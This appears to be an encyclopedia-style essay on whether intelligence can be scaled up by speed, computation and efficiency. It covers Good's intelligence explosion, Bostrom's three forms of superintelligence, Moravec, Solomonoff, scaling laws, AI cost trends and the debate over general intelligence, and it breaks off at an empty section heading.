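# Whether Intelligence Can Be Scaled Up by Faster and More Efficient Thinking

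## What it means to scale up intelligence

Scaling up intelligence means making a mind more capable by giving it more resources, such as thinking speed, computation or copies of itself, or by making better use of the resources it has. The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, but artificial intelligence (AI) has since made it a practical matter. Although nobody can run a human brain at double speed, an engineer can move a program to a faster machine or run it on ten thousand machines at once. Many forecasts of superhuman AI rest on the scaling view, which holds that speed, computation or efficiency can raise intelligence far beyond the human level. Some critics hold the many-abilities view, that intelligence is a set of distinct abilities rather than a single quantity that could be raised. Others hold the embodiment view, that intelligence arises from a brain, a body and surroundings together,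 so speeding up the brain alone gains little.

### The ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the scaling view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

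The step from "all intellectual activities" to "designing machines" is sound because the definition already includes it. The step also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, since a machine that beats every person at every mental task ranks above people however one weighs the tasks. But the definition does not guarantee that repeating the step will keep producing large gains. A better designer might produce a successor that is only slightly better, which might then manage a smaller improvement still. The argument needs the further assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers, who rebuilt the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010), called this a "proportionality thesis." He thought it was the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising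 one for an opponent to attack.

Good did not expect speed alone to be enough. He thought computer pulses would probably become a million times faster than the brain's. But the brain does a vast number of things at once (he put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections), so he thought the machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", most likely a very large artificial neural network. A critic had said on British television in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people already make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation, but the remark is an early example of treating intelligence as something one can buy more of. He was wrong to think that an ultraintelligent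 machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but his guess about neural networks has held up much better.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Good's definition describes what the machine can do but not what would make it so capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms that a greater-than-human mind might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to ways of being a better baker.

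A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, like a baker who makes a full day's usual cakes before breakfast. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do roughly a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over nine hundred years. The outside world would seem almost to stop. Bostrom describes a fast thinker watching a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours, although at ten thousand times human speed a fall of one metre would seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

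A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is like a bakery that takes on forty staff, which can fill far larger orders if the work divides into parts, but each cake takes just as long to make. The guide's example is finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Companies and governments, perhaps the closest existing things to collective intelligences, tend to be slower than the people in them.

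Quality is harder to define. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, though it need not be faster at the things they can do. In the baking analogy, this baker makes a cake that the others could not make in any amount of time. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had already asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Quality is also hard to measure. "Ten times as fast" has a plain meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten.

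Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could eventually reach the same capabilities, because each could be used to build the others. A fast mind might use its extra thinking time to invent a better kind of mind, in which case speed would eventually lead to quality. Whether this would happen is one of the main disagreements between supporters of the scaling view and its critics.

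### Models, compute and benchmarks

When Bostrom wrote, the standard example of a fast mind was a hypothetical brain emulation. People now argue about AI models instead, which work differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that engineers build these models from layers of simple processing nodes, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain, and train them on very large numbers of examples rather than writing rules for them to follow. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between nodes, called weights. In a model that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The finished model is essentially the arrangement of nodes and a very long list of weights. Unlike a baker's skill, this list can be copied by anyone who has it.

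In AI, "compute" means computation and the hardware that performs it. Training compute is the computation used to build a model. It is a large part of why a leading system costs, by the report's estimate, hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone uses the model. Larger models, which have more weights, generally need more of both.

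For years developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data with more compute. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of the gains has come from refinements after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, do markedly better in mathematics, coding and science. Researchers can now test what was once a thought experiment by keeping a model's weights fixed, letting it work for longer, and measuring how much its answers improve.

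Bostrom's forms correspond only loosely to these quantities. Running the same model on faster chips increases only its speed of thought, so it takes more steps of the same thinking in a given time. Running a thousand copies corresponds to the collective form. Letting one copy take ten times as many steps resembles speed, but the user has to wait ten times as long unless the hardware also gets faster. More training compute is partly an attempt to improve quality of thought, which is how good the thinking is for the same amount of time.

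Developers test whether any of this has worked with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results on such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. It also calls current abilities "jagged", since the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at some basic task. A higher score is good evidence that a system is better at tasks like those in the test, but further argument is needed to conclude that it is more intelligent.

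### Efficiency as a fourth lever

Greater speed, more copies and higher quality all require computation. Efficiency is how much performance a system gets from a given amount of computation, data or energy. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of computation to answer a question, and a programmer finds a way to reach the same answer with 500. The answer is no better, but the developer can now use the other 500 units in several ways. The same hardware can produce an answer in about half the time, or run two copies of the model instead of one. Alternatively, the developer can switch to a larger model that needs 1,000 units per answer, at the same cost and speed as before.

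The exchange requires extra computation up front, because the larger model has to be trained first. Efficiency with data also differs from efficiency with computation. A child who picks up a card game after watching three rounds has learned from very little data, and many people would call that clever in itself. It is less obviously clever to produce an old answer with half the computation.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asked whether a program is more intelligent than another that responds identically to every input but runs more slowly. He imagined a society of simulated people who receive more and more computing power. If they use it to speed up themselves and their simulated world equally, nothing changes for them except that the outside world appears to slow down. If they use it to add inhabitants, each individual stays as limited as before,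 though the society may produce inventions sooner. Speeding up an individual relative to its surroundings looks most like a gain in intelligence, because the individual can then think for longer before each decision. This helps only if its way of deciding makes good use of the extra computation.

### Four claims

Arguments about superhuman AI often treat the following as a single idea:

1. There is one scale on which all minds have a place, from less intelligent to more.
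2. More speed or efficiency moves a mind up that scale.
3. The scale extends far above the human level.
4. A higher place on the scale brings proportionate power in the world.

Together they yield the most dramatic form of the scaling view, in which a machine as intelligent as a person becomes vastly more intelligent, and correspondingly powerful, when it is run faster. But someone could consistently accept everything on the list except the claim about power. In chess, for example, results rank players reasonably well, more computation generally improves a program, and the best programs play far above any human, yet none of this gives a chess program power over anything else.

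Philosophers have attacked the idea of a single scale most directly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call it the "linear model" and attribute it to Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Bostrom describes a machine that starts below the human baseline, reaches it, and later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any formula for reducing this to one number is arbitrary because an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who likewise sees human intelligence as a set of more specific capacities. Other researchers instead believe in a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation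 in people's scores across many tests.

Someone who rejects the scale can still expect machines to become powerful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion does not need the scale. It needs one ability that helps to create systems with more of that same ability, with programming the obvious candidate, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Without the scale, the claims about speed and height have to be restated for each ability, which makes them narrower but easier to test.

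Chalmers and Hutter both take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, yet both separate speed from intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster. On this view, machines may well become far more intelligent than humans, but not through speed alone. Defenders of the embodiment view also reject the idea that speed alone raises intelligence, but because a faster brain would still have a body and a world that run at the old pace.

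The idea that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level has fewer supporters. Hutter illustrates such a ceiling with simple games. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and a player who has learned it cannot get any better, however fast it thinks. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no feasible computer could find it by searching every line to the end. The wider world is far more complex than either game, and Hutter doubts that humans are close to the best possible performance in it, though he says he cannot rule it out. Chalmers finds little initial plausibility in the idea that the limit lies right at the human level. That seems right, but it leaves open how far intelligence could rise above that level and what resources this would take.

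The claim about power makes the other claims matter to people outside philosophy. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and calls human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million Keyneses, though he cautioned that "the sign is uncertain".

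*The Singularity* (2012), an overview on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, lists power as a separate question from intelligence. Chalmers points out that the abilities to do science, take over the world or bring about peace might each track intelligence closely, loosely or hardly at all, so each link needs its own evidence. People who reject the idea that power grows in proportion to intelligence usually have in mind things that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as experiments, construction and getting other people's consent. Hutter's analysis lends them some support, since a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not receives less new information relative to the amount of thinking it does. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster would plan the next experiment almost at once, but would still have to wait for the current one to finish.

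## The case that thought can be scaled up

The simplest argument for the scaling view is that brains run on slow parts. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's comparison from *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange them optically at the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second.

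Bostrom estimates that neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel, which works well for recognising a face but badly for a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Signal speed also limits size. If any two parts of a brain must exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be no more than 60 centimetres apart. For signals travelling at the speed of light, the limit is 1,500 kilometres, so an electronic mind could fill a warehouse and still work as a single unit.

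Some of the advantages on Bostrom's list have nothing to do with speed. Software can have a far larger working memory than people, who can hold only four or five items at once. Each new copy also starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a newborn inherits none of its parents' knowledge. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers.

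Although a computer's clock rate is ten million times a neuron's, the gain in thinking speed would be smaller, because a computer needs many transistor operations to do the work of one neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand operations for each firing of a neuron. That would still leave a speedup of about ten thousand, the same as for Bostrom's emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon. The comparison is a good reason to think that much faster minds are physically possible, but it provides no information about what program such a mind would run.

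### Moravec and raw power

Hans Moravec, then a young roboticist at Stanford, thought that finding the program would be much easier with more computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed the disappointing progress of AI on computers that were about a million times too weak. He first estimated the shortfall for vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what it carries as an image of a million points. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he inferred that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image. At ten images a second, the brain would perform 10,000 whole-image operations every second. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one. The brain's visual system was therefore 1.6 million times faster, a figure he cut to roughly 100,000 because a program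 need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He separately estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s, based on the number of neurons and how often they can change state.

Moravec compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design to leave the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly". He argued that researchers with weak computers were spending years looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist, when more powerful computers would let them try crude methods, see which worked and refine them. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy hardware equivalent to a human brain.

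*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The note is unsigned but filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. It also denies that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, and proposes a test. By Moravec's figures, an existing computer would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process an image as thoroughly as the brain does, and a newer machine would need about nine hours. Extra speed only makes a program reach the same answer sooner, so if a brute-force method for vision existed, anyone willing to wait overnight could demonstrate it.

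Moravec's date was far too early, but his general idea has held up better. The methods that worked for vision and language were large neural networks, which need enormous amounts of computation, and researchers learned how well they worked largely by running them. The note was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough. Its author also believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but nobody has come close to showing that.

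### How much room the brain leaves

Moravec also calculated that the brain is only about a hundred-millionth as energy-efficient as physics allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He concludes that a good enough designer could build a more powerful mind that uses much less computation.

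*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an engineer with a background in neuroscience and AI hardware, accepts that the gap exists but denies that anyone can close it in practice. According to the post, the brain performs perhaps a hundred trillion operations a second at the connections between neurons, on 10 watts of power. A millionfold improvement would leave each operation with less energy than a reliable ordinary computer would need for it, by the post's estimate. Ordinary computers erase information as they work, which takes a minimum amount of energy. A "reversible" computer could in principle avoid that minimum, but probably only by becoming much larger, slower or more prone to error. The post therefore places the brain near a Pareto frontier, where a design can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. Such a design can still be far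 from a physical limit, as a well-designed car is from the speed of light.

The post also questions how much the clock-rate comparison matters. A chip with 100 billion transistors leaves nearly all of them idle if it performs one step at a time. Modern AI systems run on chips that do huge numbers of operations in parallel, much as the brain does, so they use little of the ten-million-fold advantage for longer chains of thought.

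If this is right, it is a serious objection to one route to superintelligence, in which an AI discovers a vastly better design and becomes superintelligent within days on hardware it already has. The post calls this possible but unlikely. But efficiency is output per unit of energy, so a limit on efficiency doesn't limit how much energy a machine can use. A machine exactly as efficient as a 10-watt brain, running on a 100-megawatt supply, could do the work of ten million brains. It could also run faster at lower efficiency. The post's example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, shows that superhuman performance doesn't require superhuman efficiency. AlphaZero learned no more from each game than a person would, but it played far more games than anyone could in a lifetime.

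The supply of hardware has also grown since the post appeared. The post counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world and used that number to estimate a limit on how quickly an AI could retrain itself. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of two million such chips in the third quarter of 2026.

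### When the researchers are machines

So far people have done the work of making computers faster. In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, asked what would happen once computers could do it themselves. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power available for a dollar doubled every four years, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists at work. He then let money buy artificial ones. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. R is annual spending on machine researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. His two equations are:

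dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger, and the constant A (about 0.173) reproduces the four-year doubling when c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth rate depends on the square of the community's size, c reaches infinity in a finite time instead of growing exponentially. This takes about four and a half years for R = 1, about 11 years with a tenth of the spending, and about 21 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, since most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

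Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that his own infinity depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in the 11-year case, which he likened to receiving the past century's major inventions, from relativity to large computers, in a single year.

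Yudkowsky gave a starker version in a 1996 message to the Extropians mailing list, with machine researchers that think faster instead of growing in number as Solomonoff's do. He assumed that computer power doubles every two years and that the researchers run on the computers they improve. Computer power then "doubles every two *subjective* years", meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

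| Doubling | Researchers' speed while they work on it | Calendar time it takes | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | human speed | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 times | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 times | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 times | about 34 hours | just under 4 years |

If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a "singularity". He points out that, oddly, if the argument is valid, the steady historical trend in computing speed implies its own end, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

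The economist Robin Hanson replied on the list that computer power is not the same thing as smartness. In another message in the thread, a participant answered that it need not be. The scenario starts with machines that already match human intelligence, and from there extra speed is enough. That answer is fair as far as it goes, and it shows how modest the argument's demands on intelligence are. Its other demands are heavier:

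1. Machines fully replace human researchers, and faster chips make them think proportionately faster.
2. Thinking is the only part of the work that takes time, so nobody has to wait for a factory or an experiment.
3. Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before.
4. Many more doublings are possible before physics prevents them.

The four-year figure depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the intervals become 2 years, 18 months, about 13 months and so on, and the total rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much thinking, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added speed, and computers keep doubling every two years. If each takes three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows even though the researchers keep speeding up. Hanson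 had raised this possibility in the same exchange, saying that people knew far too little to rule it out. Toby Ord has since analysed the doubling argument in detail, and David Thorstad argues against the wider idea of runaway self-improvement in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Waiting times can also limit how fast computers improve. If each new generation of chips takes at least six months to build, however fast the designers think, computing speed can double at most twice a year. Physical limits seem less pressing. Hutter expects physical law to rule out a literal infinity, but he thinks today's computers are so far from those limits that reaching them would still transform the world.

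### Better designers

Chalmers wanted an argument in which machines become more intelligent, not just faster. In *The Singularity* he uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that, unless something intervenes, people will build AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++.

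The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people produce the first human-level machine. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents who get better at it do not have more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning look much more promising, because a programmer can improve the code or train a larger system.

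Chalmers repeats Good's reasoning to get from AI+ to AI++. This step relies on the proportionality thesis, which says that greater intelligence brings a matching gain in design ability. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation. But Chalmers also describes a case in which the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The gains never stop, but together they never raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting level.

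Chalmers thinks the optimistic case is at least as plausible. A small increase in ability might lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger, and he points to the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person designs. One can doubt how much this example proves, because Turing worked when the theory of computation was new, and an equally exceptional mind might achieve less in a field where others have already made the easy discoveries. The thesis also assumes that one can put percentages on intelligence.

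Chalmers sorts the obstacles to an explosion into three types. Structural obstacles include diminishing returns, an upper limit to intelligence, and local maxima, which are designs that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows is only weakly connected to the abilities people care about. The third type includes outside events that stop the process, such as a disaster or deliberate prevention, and a lack of desire to continue. Chalmers and Hutter both consider lack of desire the most likely of these to prevent an explosion, though Hutter adds that it is not very likely. Their judgement rests on confidence that no structural obstacle lies just above the human level, but they had little direct evidence for this when they wrote.

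### What machine learning has added

Machine learning has since supplied evidence about one method that can be extended. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to program in what human masters understand, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions. The same thing happened about twenty years later in Go, where programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton found the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to build in what they know, and doing so usually helps for a while.

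Sutton's history supports Moravec, with the qualification that people still had to invent the general methods. It also doesn't say how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and found that performance followed a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For training compute, used in the best proportions, the law is approximately:

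L = (C₀/C)^0.05

The graph's horizontal axis shows C, the training compute. Its vertical axis shows L, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in passages it has not seen. C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The regularity of this relationship impressed developers, since they could train small models and estimate how much better a large one would be before training it.

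Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They wrote the loss as E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A, B and E are fitted constants. The equation implies that a developer with more compute should increase N and D at about the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the increase into model size. To test this, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on more than four times as much text as an earlier model with 280 billion weights. Chinchilla took about the same compute to train but did better on a wide range of tests, because the team had divided that compute more efficiently between model size and training text.

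The constant E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. It is a limit on predicting text, not on intelligence. Loss is generally an indirect guide to ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which benchmark scores rise with training compute along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as they approach full marks. A small, predictable fall in loss can therefore accompany a large jump on one test and no change on another.

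Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, though it counts inference as well as training and also credits better algorithms and data. The returns to training compute alone have become harder to isolate. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Reasoning models receive extra training, often through rewards for correct answers, but they also use more compute each time they answer, so the difference cannot be credited to training alone.

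Spending has multiplied while the index has risen by steady increments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This looks like the scaling laws' pattern of steady gains at steeply rising cost, but the spending also pays for research and for serving customers, and a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside it. The figures are good evidence that the overall method still works, but they don't show how much difference ten times more training compute would make with everything else held constant.

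### Cheaper is not the same as better

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. That is six times as fast as the price of computing fell. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

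The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and by less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can at first charge a premium, which competition then removes, so part of the decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than greater efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two. They found that the price of a given score on three benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked at models whose weights anyone can download and run, which reduced the effect of profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

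Other measures give much smaller declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examined list prices across the whole market, adjusted for the models' capability, and found that the price per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, fell about 40% a year. It could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. These results are compatible with Roodman and Bye's because Roodman and Bye describe a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index describes the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also says that the per-task data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's estimate.

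Both models in the GPQA example score 75%, but the later one does so for less money. Even a 13-fold fall in cost does not make a model 13 times more intelligent. The saving is a huge gain for someone with thousands of routine questions, but by itself it doesn't help someone with one question that neither model can answer. It raises performance only if the developer can spend it on something that improves the answers.

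Developers can, to some extent, use efficiency gains to get better performance from a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues compared progress on GPQA Diamond with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the test. With cost held constant, scores still improved, at about half the unadjusted rate. Roughly half of the measured progress therefore came with higher spending on each run. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance became cheap.

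## The case that intelligence is many abilities, not one quantity

The evidence that people have a general intelligence is more than a century old. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared how pupils at an English preparatory school ranked in their lessons, in music, and in telling which of two nearly identical tones was higher. For each pair of rankings he calculated a correlation, a number that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and mathematics and English at 0.64. Even telling tones apart correlated with classics at 0.66. Every correlation was positive, so a boy who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others.

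Spearman thought the true correlations were even higher, because measurement errors make any ranking less accurate. To correct for this, he divided the correlation between two measures by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are each measure's correlation with itself when repeated. He checked the formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the man's two rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation, 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), is almost exactly 1, as it should be when both are aiming at the same bands. When Spearman applied the formula to twelve pairs of groups of mental tests, the average was also 1.00. He concluded that every test measured "one great common Intellective Function", along with something specific to that test.

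He had tested only 123 people, but later research has confirmed the pattern of positive correlations many times. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that the general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance, or spread, in people's intelligence test scores. The factor also helps predict school results, income and how long people live.

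That is strong evidence about how people differ, but weaker evidence about what intelligence consists of, because a factor can only reflect abilities that vary between people. If everyone had equally good memory, memory would contribute nothing to the general factor, even though nobody could think without it. The factor also leaves roughly half of the variation in scores unexplained.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

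Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed that people have eight largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic. Gardner and a co-author accepted that substantial correlations between these intelligences would invalidate the claim that they are independent.

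Beth Visser, in *Beyond g*, tested Gardner's theory of eight independent intelligences by giving 200 people two measures of each ability. Scores for most of the eight were correlated, according to Waterhouse (2023) in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*. Gardner objected that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic, although Visser had included nonverbal measures for most of the abilities. He has not supplied standard tests of his own. Waterhouse also describes a study in which 294 children took tasks based on Gardner's theory and a conventional aptitude battery. Scores on the Gardner-based tasks formed a single factor, which counts against eight independent intelligences. But the researchers found no general factor common to both sets of tests, which is also a difficulty for Spearman's theory of general intelligence.

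Gardner also held that each intelligence has its own dedicated network in the brain. Waterhouse answers that brain networks typically serve several functions, and that no researcher has directly looked for the eight networks Gardner's theory requires. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* defends Gardner by matching more than 500 existing studies of brain function to the skills on his list. But a skill can have a characteristic pattern of brain activity and still share much of its network with other skills. The case that the abilities are independent looks poor, but they can still be different abilities, just as height and weight are different measurements even though they are correlated.

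### Thomson's dice

Positive correlations do not require a single cause. Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, demonstrated this with dice. He invented ten "tests" and let each one's score be the total of a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have s of them in common, their scores correlate at:

r = s/√(n₁n₂)

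Two of his tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 0.24. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one of the ten tests and the other 36 towards between two and five, so there was no general factor.

Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and analysed the totals as if they were marks. Under Spearman's criterion, if one general factor lies behind all the correlations, the columns of the correlation table should be proportional to each other, and a measure of their agreement should be near 1. Without such a factor, Spearman expected zero or less. The dice totals gave a value of 1.04. This showed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from a set of overlapping smaller ones, and Thomson did not conclude that general ability was a fiction.

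In later work Thomson suggested that the mind contains many elementary "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. Gavan Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond able to help with any test is a piece of general ability, so Thomson had divided Spearman's factor into parts without eliminating it. This is a good objection to the later theory, but it does not apply to the dice of 1916, none of which could help with every test. Tredoux also points out that hard problems often have steps that depend on each other, so putting more bonds to work at once may not solve them. The later model implies that ability grows in proportion to the number of bonds, yet brain size and intelligence correlate at only about 0.4 among adults.

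Process overlap theory, a modern descendant of Thomson's idea, replaces his anonymous bonds with psychological processes. Conway and colleagues hold that many tests share some processes for controlling attention and also draw on more specialised verbal or spatial ones, but that no single process is used in every test. In their theory, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another, because the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of getting through each part. If a puzzle needs spatial skill, which a person applies successfully 90% of the time, and attention, which holds up 50% of the time, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50%, whereas raising attention to 90% would raise it to 81%.

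The theory is incomplete, since its proponents admit that they cannot yet specify the attention processes. But it shows why the dispute matters for scaling. If the general factor is the speed at which a person processes information, as some psychologists have argued, one adjustment could improve almost everything a person does. No single adjustment would do this if overlapping processes produce the factor, and improving the wrong process would achieve very little.

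### No ladder of minds

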